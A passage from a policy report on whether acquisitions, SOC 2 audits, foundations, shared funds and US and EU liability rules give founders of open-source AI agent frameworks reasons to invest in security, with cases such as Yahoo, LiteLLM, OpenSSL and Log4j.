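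Fortune (2017), citing a company filing, reported that Verizon's chief executive told a Yahoo director that a price cut of up to $925m could be appropriate. The companies settled on $350m, about 7% of the price. Albanesius reported that Yahoo also agreed to pay half of certain later fines and legal costs, and to remain responsible for shareholder lawsuits and any investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

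This is unusually good evidence because the same buyer priced the same company twice. Both thefts had already happened when Verizon made its first offer, but Verizon didn't know about them, so they didn't lower the price. The SEC later found that Yahoo's security staff had known of the 2014 theft within days, but that Yahoo's July 2016 agreement with Verizon denied any significant breach. Some of the $350m cut was presumably for the effects of publicity, such as lawsuits and departing users, so it doesn't measure how much Verizon would have paid for better security.

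Even the second price was based on incomplete information. In October 2017, four months after the sale closed, Verizon announced that the 2013 attack had affected all three billion Yahoo accounts. Similarly, the hotel company Marriott bought its rival Starwood for about $13bn in 2016. It didn't discover until 2018 that attackers had been in Starwood's reservation system since 2014.

Surveys suggest acquirers care about security, but organisations with a commercial interest in security paid for the best-known ones. (ISC)², which certifies security professionals, surveyed 250 American deal specialists in 2019, and 86% said a publicly reported breach would lower the price they put on a company. Forescout, which sells network security, surveyed more than 2,700 managers the same year, and 53% said their organisation had encountered a security problem serious enough to endanger a deal. Neither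 survey gives the difference in price between a well-secured company and a careless one that hasn't yet had a breach, the figure that matters most to a founder deciding how much to spend on security.

Yahoo's 7% price cut is smaller than the 20% assumed in the earlier hypothetical example. If an incident lowered that company's price by 7%, the $2m of security work would be worth only about $0.2m to its shareholders, instead of $0.54m. But a small company could easily lose a larger percentage than Yahoo did, because the acquirer might cancel the deal.

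### Buying a security company

Some acquirers are willing to pay for security. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws, and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents. OpenAI didn't disclose the price, but investors had valued Promptfoo at $119m in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). SecurityWeek (2026) counted 13 deals involving AI companies among the 426 security acquisitions it tracked in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

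Promptfoo's founders sold security, so they had a strong reason to invest in it. The founder of an agent framework sells something else, and an acquirer that owns a tool like Promptfoo's may be less concerned about careless code because it can repair the code cheaply after the sale. The same tool would also make it easier to inspect a framework before buying it. We can't tell which effect is larger without comparing the acquisition prices of secure and insecure frameworks, and those of Langflow and Flowise are not public.

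### What a SOC 2 report covers

Customers have less access than an acquirer does, but there are more of them and they come back every year. A large business often sends a prospective supplier a long security questionnaire. Many suppliers also pay for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls (the rules and routines that protect customers' data). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Some organisations use these reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier, according to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*.

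A SOC 2 report covers a company and the service it provides. The accountants might check that staff review each other's code and lose access when they leave, but never install the free edition to see whether it requires a login. A company could therefore have a clean report even though its framework has dangerous defaults. Free users would have trouble checking what the report covers, because suppliers may show it only to certain readers, such as customers.

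The supplier also chooses and pays the accountants, an arrangement that Anderson had found unsatisfactory in security evaluations decades earlier. Dozens of software vendors now promise to shorten the process, in some cases to a few hours, and refer clients to accounting firms in their networks, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the magazine that some firms' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with those firms, but the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, evidently shares the concern. In May 2026 it warned the accountants who review other firms' work about identical reports and tests, which it considers a breach of professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address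 SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers who see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines may now compare about five reports instead of relying on one.

### LiteLLM: a certified company and a stolen password

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use more than 100 language models through one interface. Some agent frameworks install it automatically as a component. The company behind it sells an enterprise edition. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

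On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Both versions contained code designed to collect users' passwords and cloud keys and send them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. A researcher told TechInformed that the malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed a user's machine. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, there would have been almost 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, safe versions.

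The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated release process. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the process picked up one that attackers had altered. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identified two other mistakes: the scanner shared an environment with the rest of the release process, and LiteLLM kept its long-lived publishing credentials there as environment variables. The altered scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to publish under LiteLLM's name.

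People who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official container image were not affected, because both used pinned versions of their components. Those at risk had installed the free package directly or used other software that installed it.

### What Delve and its accuser say

TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that LiteLLM had obtained its certificates with help from Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing audits. Before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver had accused the company of fraud, alleging in *Delve* that it generated identical reports for all its clients and that these falsely claimed independent verification.

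Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says it only collects information and supplies templates, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports. It later offered customers free new audits. The founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways".

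LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced on 30 March that the company would get new certificates with help from Vanta, another compliance firm, and look for independent auditors. The announcement, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, does not mention Delve.

These statements don't settle whether LiteLLM's original certificates were sound, or whether the audits covered its release process. A careful auditor might well have objected to keeping release credentials where an outside tool could read them. But even if everything DeepDelver alleges is true, the attack began with Trivy, and many companies with properly earned certificates could have made the same mistakes.

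### A second certificate and a second attack

Later events at LiteLLM are more informative about SOC 2, because they don't depend on the dispute over Delve. LiteLLM published a new SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September 2026. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says an independent auditor validated the report, and suggests sending it to any security team that needs it "for a vendor review". Forty-three days later, LiteLLM's release process published another compromised version, 1.107.0, as Jensen and Wang (2026) reported in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The March attack hadn't affected the official container images, but this one also reached LiteLLM's container registries.

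Between the two attacks, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments. It also hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the part of LiteLLM that customers run as a server, and started paying outsiders for bug reports, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* (2026). By October it had a director of security, Oliver Jensen. After the second attack, LiteLLM (2026) announced further changes, including to how often it releases new versions, and in November it published a post on a review by Trail of Bits, which had audited OpenClaw.

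Both times, a customer who relied on the certificate alone would have been badly informed. The October attack doesn't prove that the September report was wrong, because a Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended. Two incidents at one company also can't show whether certified companies suffer fewer attacks on average.

### What Washington asked of its suppliers

A government can ask for more than most customers because it buys so much. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the standards agency NIST published a set of secure development practices after a 2021 presidential order. In September 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from each software producer that it followed those practices. The government approved a standard form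 for these statements in March 2024.

The form covered some of the weaknesses that later appeared at LiteLLM. Producers had to confirm, for example, that they separated and protected their build environments. But the rule exempted open-source software that an agency downloaded for free directly from the project. A company had to sign the form for an enterprise edition it sold to the government, but not for a free edition that another agency was running.

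The budget office withdrew the rule on 23 January 2026, two months before the first attack on LiteLLM. It said the process was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Each agency now decides for itself what to ask for.

The budget office was right that the rule was unproven. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies that signed the form had fewer flaws or repaired them faster, and the form had been in use for less than two years. It is less clear whether the rule was burdensome. Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, a software industry association, had not found it especially burdensome, and that its main concern had been that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. But SAFECode's members have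 mature security programmes, and a framework company with ten employees might have found the paperwork much harder. A company could sign without anyone checking its code, so the withdrawal may have reduced security less than it seems.

### Repair deadlines and voluntary standards

Under a directive that CISA issued in November 2021, civilian federal agencies must meet a deadline to repair or remove software with a flaw listed in the KEV catalog. They had three weeks for the Langflow flaw that CISA listed on 5 May 2025. Because the duty falls on the agency rather than the software's maker, it also covers free downloads.

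Some evidence suggests that the deadlines work. Bitsight, which sells security ratings, found in 2024 that the federal agencies covered by the directive were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet them, though the agencies may have been better run to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. The pressure also comes very late, because CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. It listed Langflow's flaw 648 days after the first public report, when the maintainers had already released a fix. An agency that removes a free program doesn't reduce its maker's revenue, though a listing is embarrassing for a company that wants government customers.

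NIST began work on standards for agents in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, partly by bringing companies together and finding gaps in existing standards. The initiative is voluntary and too new to have had a measurable effect on security. It could still matter to free users if maintainers build the standards into the code that everyone downloads. NIST's earlier development practices were also voluntary until the budget office made them a condition of sale.

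The accounting body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are also testing a certification for AI systems and agents. According to Journal of Accountancy, it should launch fully in early 2027. If suppliers choose and pay the assessors, the certification may have the same problem as SOC 2.

### Terms for buying an agent framework

A better purchasing standard would test what the software does and cover the free edition. The following terms would address most of the failures described so far. The time limits are suggestions, but 30 days seems achievable because LangChain repaired a critical flaw in 20.

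| Term | How the buyer can check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A new installation requires a login and refuses connections from other machines | Install the free edition and try to get in | Langflow's automatic login |
| The agent starts in a sandbox, or asks before running risky commands | Give a test agent harmful instructions | OpenClaw's default of full access |
| The supplier repairs serious flaws within 30 days, in the free and paid editions together | Compare the dates of private reports and releases, which the supplier must publish | Langflow's 613-day wait for a login; MinIO's repair for the paid product only |
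| Outside tools can't read publishing credentials, which expire quickly | Inspect the release process | The first attack on LiteLLM |
| The buyer chooses the auditor, who examines the free edition too | Read the auditor's contract and full report | Certificates from auditors whom the supplier picked |
| Security fixes continue for two years after a sale or the end of development | Put the promise in a contract that binds any new owner | The abandonment of MinIO's free edition |

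An engineer can do some of these checks in an afternoon by installing a framework and testing its defaults, and the results are harder to fake than answers on a questionnaire. The sandbox requirement would meet more resistance because it makes agents less useful. Buyers could accept a less restrictive default on a personal computer than on a shared server.

One customer rarely has enough influence to impose all this. A business that pays $40,000 a year can't insist on security work that costs $400,000, but 20 such customers together pay $800,000. They would need to agree on the same terms, and each has some reason to let the others negotiate. A government could solve this by publishing terms that private buyers copy into their own contracts. Unlike the EU's mandatory rules, such terms would bind only companies that want to sell to those buyers.

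Such demands would also not reach projects that sell nothing. An agency that wants to run OpenClaw has no supplier to negotiate with, and a volunteer can hardly promise two years of repairs. The agency could run the tests itself and send its fixes to the maintainers, or it could buy from a company that builds a product on the framework and make that company responsible for security.

For a founder who plans to sell, the promise of fixes after a sale may be the most important contract term. An acquirer would have to maintain the free edition for two more years, so it would estimate the cost and deduct it from its offer. Badly written code would cost more to maintain, so the founder would have a reason to improve it before the sale.

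## Do foundations and shared funds pay for the missing security work?

Foundations keep a project from being sold for profit, but few pay enough people to keep its code secure. Shared funds have paid for a lot of searching for security flaws and some repairs, but two-thirds of the flaws that one large programme had reported still had no patch in early November 2026.

### What a foundation can own

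A foundation is a nonprofit that can hold a project's name, domain and code, take in money and hire staff. It can't pay profits to founders or investors, so a founder who gives it a project gives up the chance to sell that project. Holding the domain can be especially useful. Funnull took control of polyfill.io by buying its domain and GitHub account, and a foundation that owned both would have had little reason to sell them.

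Foundations can also hire programmers, but many of the large ones spend their money on administration, legal help and events, and leave the code to volunteers or programmers employed by companies. The OpenClaw Foundation is an exception, with six full-time engineers. It gained another sponsor, Red Hat, in September 2026 (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

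Other bodies own nothing and pay for security work on projects that belong to someone else.

| Model | Example | What it owns | Who does the security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella body for many projects | Agentic AI Foundation | Usually the projects' names and web addresses | Mostly each project's own maintainers |
| Foundation for one project | OpenClaw Foundation | Not public in OpenClaw's case | Its staff, with help from companies |
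| Fund | Alpha-Omega, part of the Linux Foundation | Nothing | Auditors and engineers whom the fund pays |

### Heartbleed: a foundation with $2,000 a year in donations

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that became public in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and private keys from servers that used the library. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw left 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites open to attack.

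OpenSSL already had a foundation. OpenSSL's *Sponsorship and Donations* describes it as a nonprofit corporation without charitable tax status, although CoinDesk's *OpenSSL Software Foundation Now Accepts Bitcoin Donations* called it a for-profit organisation in 2014. In a post quoted in *Economics of Free Software* (2014), the foundation's fundraiser, Steve Marquess, wrote that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours of work a year on more than half a million lines of code.

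That calculation leaves out the foundation's income from support contracts and consulting, which brought its total to less than $1m a year. But those customers were paying for work they needed themselves. ACM Queue described the foundation as little more than a consultancy for a government cryptography test. A customer who needs a certificate has no particular reason to pay for a review of old code. Similarly, an open-core company's business customers pay for single sign-on, not for work on the free edition's defaults.

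In the week after Heartbleed became public, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000 to OpenSSL. Much more came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation set up in response to the bug. It paid for an audit and two full-time developers, and other donations paid for two more. The initiative's first two developers were Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. Both were already key maintainers, so the money paid for more of their time rather than for new expertise.

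Walden measured what happened next by fitting separate trends to the months before and after the change. Code changes rose from about 46 a month to nearly 170. Developers deleted about 11% of the code, including support for obsolete systems and insecure old protocols. They also began requiring a second person to review each change. People reported 91 flaws from 2014 to 2016, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. They reported far fewer from 2017 to 2019, and those flaws were less severe on average.

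Some of this improvement would have happened without the money. Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous, and the number of people who had contributed code rose from 51 to 554, though most of them made only one change. Walden studied only OpenSSL and had no similar library to compare it with. Still, occasional volunteers seldom restructure a difficult codebase or write a release policy, so the four paid developers probably account for much of the improvement.

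The 2016 audit seems to have mattered less than the staff. Only one published OpenSSL flaw is credited to the auditors. All 16 flaws with a reported discovery method were found by fuzzing, which uses a program to feed another program huge numbers of odd inputs and see what breaks. This isn't a fair comparison, because most reports don't include a method, but unlike an audit, fuzzing can continue every day.

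### Log4Shell: good procedures and no reviewer

The Apache Software Foundation is a much larger nonprofit than OpenSSL's was, and it hosts hundreds of projects, including Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record what they do. In 2013, Log4j's volunteers accepted a feature from an outside contributor that let the library look up information on other computers. If an attacker could get a program to record a certain piece of text, perhaps by typing it into a form, Log4j would fetch the attacker's code and run it. Nobody reported this flaw, now known as Log4Shell, until November 2021.

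The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that Apache had clear roles for vetting, testing and approving new code, and that it released fixes quickly. The board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the Log4j flaw in 2013, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for one. Apache's developers told the board that automated testing would have missed the flaw and that an extensive audit might have found it.

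One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell, about as much as 16 people work in a year. Reviewing the vulnerable feature when it was added in 2013 would have taken a tiny fraction of that time, but nobody knew then which feature in which library needed the review. Paying experts to check every new feature in every popular library would cost far more than that one review, and Apache couldn't have charged Log4j's users for it because it didn't know who they were.

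OpenSSL and Log4j had no investors waiting for a sale, yet nearly all of the thousands of rich companies using each project left the security work to somebody else, as Varian's model predicts. A foundation removes the founder's reason to neglect security before an exit, but it doesn't solve this older free-rider problem.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects: Block's Goose, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructions to coding agents. By 22 October 2026 it had ten, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). One of the newest is Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which runs agents' code inside sandboxes. Any framework could use it, but the project's membership in the foundation doesn't oblige anyone to turn a sandbox on by default.

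The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members in February, according to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, and announced 305 in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its published fees, shown below, are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Fee | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
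| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for a shared seat on the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Working groups; can nominate people for committees |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | Free | Can propose working groups; no vote |

Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee, which reviews new projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a project needs votes from more than half of the full committee (at least five of eight) and then the board's approval. The Platinum members at launch were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

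The foundation's security work consists mainly of drafting common rules. One of its seven working groups covers security and privacy, and another covers how agents prove their identity. Nalley, who works at AWS and chairs the board, gives the Model Context Protocol as an example of where such rules can help. The protocol connects programs that have never dealt with each other, so an attacker can trick them into granting access. If the protocol's maintainers solve that problem once, every framework that uses it can benefit.

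Projects in the Agentic AI Foundation receive GitHub and Cloudflare services, AI coding help for maintainers and publicity, but its *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* says, "The project team keeps doing the work." The published benefits don't mention a security engineer. If the membership fees are annual, as they usually are at such bodies, the eight Platinum members alone pay $2.8m a year. Ten security engineers at $200,000 each would cost $2m, so the foundation could probably afford one for each project if its members preferred that to conferences and other services.

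The newest projects get even less. In September 2026 the foundation opened an entry level called Sandbox (unrelated to the sandboxes that restrict agents). In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026), the foundation's technical head, describes its offer as "No funding, no marketing, no scanning." He also writes that a project with one maintainer and sudden popularity is in "the highest-risk position in open source". OpenClaw was in that position in January 2026. Under the new rules, such a project could get a neutral home, which might attract more maintainers, but no money to pay them.

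To move up a level, a project needs two unrelated organisations using it in production, code from at least two organisations over six months, and a written plan. Surtani's list contains no security test, although the guide for applicants includes a request for clear security practices. LF AI & Data, another umbrella body within the Linux Foundation, demands more of its most advanced projects, which must earn the gold level of a badge for good development practices. The badge scheme began after Heartbleed, and OpenSSL passed at the basic level in 2016. The projects also need 1,000 GitHub stars, which are a weaker sign of quality.

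Entry rules like these make it hard to tell whether foundations improve security. Until September, the Agentic AI Foundation admitted only projects already in wide use, and projects with many users and several contributing companies would tend to fix flaws faster under any owner. As with venture funding, a fair study would have to compare foundation projects with similar projects outside any foundation.

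### Grants and training

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5m in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands of projects". If 200,000 projects shared the money equally, each would get about $60, so the managers have to choose a few.

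One grant from Alpha-Omega pays for an AI security engineer at the Eclipse Foundation, an umbrella body for other open-source projects. Foundations usually lack such an employee. Hiring one may be the best use of grant money, since the engineer can work on many projects and learn how each one operates, but it will take a year or two to see how many flaws this fixes.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays maintainers to learn to do security work themselves. GitHub announced it in November 2024 with $1.25m for 125 projects, each of which would get $10,000 and three weeks of security training. By August 2025, 71 projects had taken part, and GitHub said they had fixed more than 1,100 flaws found by its code scanner. That is about $650 a flaw, which is very cheap, but scanners report trivial problems as well as serious ones, and GitHub was counting the results of its own programme.

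### Patch the Planet and the queue for repairs

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, the programme that later audited OpenClaw. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project, using OpenAI's models to search for flaws, and then writes patches as well as reports. The first week covered 19 projects, including curl and freenginx, the version of nginx that Dounin started after the dispute with F5. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, maintainers had accepted 37 of the 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) from that week, and 19 of the 51 publicly reported problems already had a fix. Trail of Bits had reported other flaws privately.

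The models saved the most time in searching for flaws. One of them built a complete fuzzing setup for a much-reviewed library in under a day, a job that Trail of Bits thought would take one of its specialists two or three weeks. But the models also report many flaws that don't exist and tend to rate everything as critical. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers checked every security finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer.

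By early November the programme had grown to 72 codebases, and its running tally shows where the work piles up.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Still waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |

According to figures from Trail of Bits, maintainers accepted about 24 patches a week over about 20 weeks, with 1,583 problems remaining. At that rate, dealing with the rest would take more than a year, even if nobody found another. Not all of them are security flaws, and some recent ones will have been waiting only a few days. But this programme has professional engineers whose stated aim is to fix problems, and most projects have no such help.

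Most projects do get the reports, however. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week and takes five hours to confirm and repair a real flaw and one hour to reject a false report. One of each per week takes six hours, which is manageable. If AI tools raise that to five real flaws and 20 false reports, the work takes 45 hours. A grant that paid only for finding more flaws would add to the backlog of reports. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) describes the same tools as both an enormous opportunity and a mounting burden for open-source projects.

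A backlog of unrepaired flaws is also more dangerous now that, as Cal.com argued, attackers can search public code with AI. These tools are making it harder to justify delaying repairs to flaws that would once have taken an expert weeks to find.

Maintainers can fix security problems quickly when reports are good and somebody is there to read them. Trail of Bits privately reported eight problems to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, who wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. The flaw in Langflow's code check went unfixed far longer, even though a stranger had reported it for free.

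### Do sponsors get the security they want or the security users need?

Companies that pay for a foundation may steer it towards their own needs. The day after the Agentic AI Foundation's launch, the developer Melvin Carvalho wrote on a mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that other bodies, such as the Eclipse Foundation, also charge fees, mostly to pay managers and administrators. That is a fair answer to the claim that the foundation sells influence, but it also confirms that the money seldom reaches maintainers.

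The voting rules partly support the objection. On an earlier version of its *Members* page, the foundation promised Platinum members "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". Anthropic and OpenAI, which each appoint a member of the technical committee, contributed two of the four projects that joined in October. IBM, which owns Langflow, employs the chairs of at least two working groups, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

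The foundation's largest sponsors compete, so none of them can easily run it for its own benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI developed an extension to the Model Context Protocol together after the protocol moved to the foundation, and anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. Sponsors also run this software and suffer when it is insecure. Their interests are closest to users' on shared protocols and serious bugs. They diverge more on defaults, because a bank with a security department can change a bad default, while someone running an agent at home may never notice it.

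Companies that donate to these funds have their own interests too. It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security* points out that the donors' own tools helped create the flood of reports that the grants are meant to help maintainers handle. Patch the Planet gives maintainers six months of a paid ChatGPT subscription, and some will presumably buy one afterward. None of this makes the patches worse. The greater danger is that a company will stop giving when its priorities change, leaving a project that relies on its help with more known flaws than before.

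Foundations are also least likely to take in projects whose founders have most to gain from an exit. The companies that gave projects to the Agentic AI Foundation, such as Block, Anthropic and Alibaba, make their money from something else. LangChain, CrewAI and n8n aren't among the ten projects, which is unsurprising because a founder who hopes to sell a company for $100m is unlikely to give away its best-known product first. A fund could still pay for repairs to LangChain's widely used free code, but donors may well ask why they should pay for security at a company that investors value at $3bn.

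## Would legal liability change what founders spend?

Liability would probably make founders spend more on security once they sell a product, but it would have less effect before then. The European Union, which has gone furthest in imposing liability, exempts most free code from its new penalties, and American law rarely makes anyone pay for flaws in such code.

### Why American users rarely recover their losses

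Suppose an attacker gets into a free AI agent framework, steals a small company's cloud keys and runs up a bill of $200,000. If the company sues the framework's developers in the United States, its first obstacle is the licence, which normally disclaims all liability. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. The company could claim negligence instead, but under the economic loss rule, courts in most states refuse to compensate purely financial losses in cases like this.

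Paying customers have a contract, though it often caps damages at about a year's fees. They may recover more than that if the supplier was grossly negligent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500m and sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let its gross negligence claim go ahead. Few users of a free framework could afford a lawsuit like that.

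Courts have been more willing to treat software as a product when somebody has died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies after a teenage boy who used its product killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the point. Even if other courts follow that decision, someone whose agent leaks passwords will still face the economic loss rule.

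Attempts to change the law have moved slowly. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration asked Congress to make software companies liable for neglecting reasonable precautions, but to spare open-source developers. Congress has not passed such a law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developers of AI systems over defective designs and missing warnings, and would restrict contract terms that waive liability. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

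California has gone a little further. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself there by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't override a licence or the economic loss rule. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### When free code counts as commercial in Europe

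The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for software and connected devices supplied in the EU, wherever their makers are based. It applies in full only to products supplied commercially. Charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial supply, but a developer can also come under the rules by using free software to sell something else, or by requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising.

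Under the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, a free app for private internet connections counts as commercial if users can pay for extra servers through it, but a free tool doesn't count as commercial merely because its author also offers optional training. Judging by these examples, a free framework that steers its users towards the company's paid platform could be classed as either commercial or non-commercial.

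The source of a developer's funding doesn't determine whether a framework counts as commercial. That rule protects projects that accept grants or sponsorship, but as written it covers venture capital too. A start-up could raise $20m, give away a framework for three years and sell nothing, and its funding alone wouldn't make the framework commercial. During those years, the founder may be collecting the downloads and stars that attract a buyer. An authority could argue that the framework is commercial because the company plans to charge later, since the act's preamble mentions "an intention to monetise" as a sign of commercial activity. But the preamble also says that open-source software its maker doesn't monetise shouldn't count as commercial activity.

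A company with a free and a paid edition counts as a manufacturer for the paid edition and an open-source steward for the free one, even if the code is almost identical, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance. A steward gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but doesn't supply it commercially itself. Software that runs only on the company's own servers is usually outside the act.

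The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects it to influence how national authorities enforce the act.

### What manufacturers and stewards have to do

The two roles carry very different duties.

| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess the risks, remove known exploitable flaws and choose secure defaults | Have a written security policy |
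| Repairs | Fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years | Encourage the developers to handle flaws effectively |
| Other people's components | Check them, and share any repairs with their maintainers | No specific duty |
| Flaws that attackers are using | Report them to the authorities | Report them, if involved in the development |
| Maximum fine | €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

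Langflow's old automatic login would be very hard to defend as a secure default, and the 613-day wait for Langflow's first fix would be hard to count as repair without delay. It is less clear whether OpenClaw's default of running commands without asking would violate the act, which ties its requirements to each product's risks and intended use. OpenClaw's developers could argue that its users want unrestricted commands.

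Sceptics reasonably worry that rules like these lead to box-ticking, since most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products. Agent frameworks aren't named on the act's lists of important and critical products, some of which need an outside assessment. But national authorities can demand a company's documents and carry out joint inspections, including of products they have bought under a false identity. An inspector who installs a framework can see within minutes whether it requires a password.

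The largest possible fine depends on who owns the product. It is the higher of €15m and 2.5% of turnover, so it stays at €15m until turnover passes €600m. A start-up with €2m in revenue therefore faces a maximum of €15m. If a group with €60bn in turnover buys it, and the authorities count the whole group, the maximum rises to €1.5bn. Authorities have to take a company's size into account, so a start-up's fine would probably be far below the maximum. But the higher maximum gives a large acquirer a new reason to look closely at the code it is buying.

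Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Versions on the market before then are exempt from the security requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them. A new feature that increases the risk usually counts as a substantial modification, and agent frameworks add features all the time. According to Orrick, however, such a change doesn't require the company to bring an entire older product up to standard. An unsafe default from 2026 could therefore remain for some time after the deadline.

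### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as an attack that puts malicious code into a product. These duties also cover products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

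The second attack on LiteLLM came about six weeks after the rules took effect. The company would have had to warn the authorities within a day of finding out if it supplies its enterprise edition in the EU and the attack affected that edition. The act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users. A founder selling a company can no longer lawfully keep quiet about an exploited flaw until the deal closes. But the duty starts only when the company becomes aware of an attack, so it doesn't make founders look for attacks.

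Small enterprises and microenterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still meet the later deadlines.

The starting date for stewards is less certain. The act's general reporting article took effect in September 2026, but the separate article that extends it to stewards appears to apply only from December 2027. According to LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects*, the Linux Foundation's legal entities act as stewards for the projects they host and have nonetheless been responsible for filing reports since September 2026. Maintainers only have to tell those entities when something goes wrong.

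The EU has kept to its timetable so far, but some details are unfinished. According to the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the Commission was still working in June 2026 on technical standards and on guidance about how the act fits with the AI Act, and it hoped to adopt the guidance by the end of the year. A framework company that wants to comply early may have to guess some of what the authorities will expect.

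### Compensation for people who are harmed

Fines go to governments, so victims need a different law to claim compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can't use a licence to remove the right to compensation.

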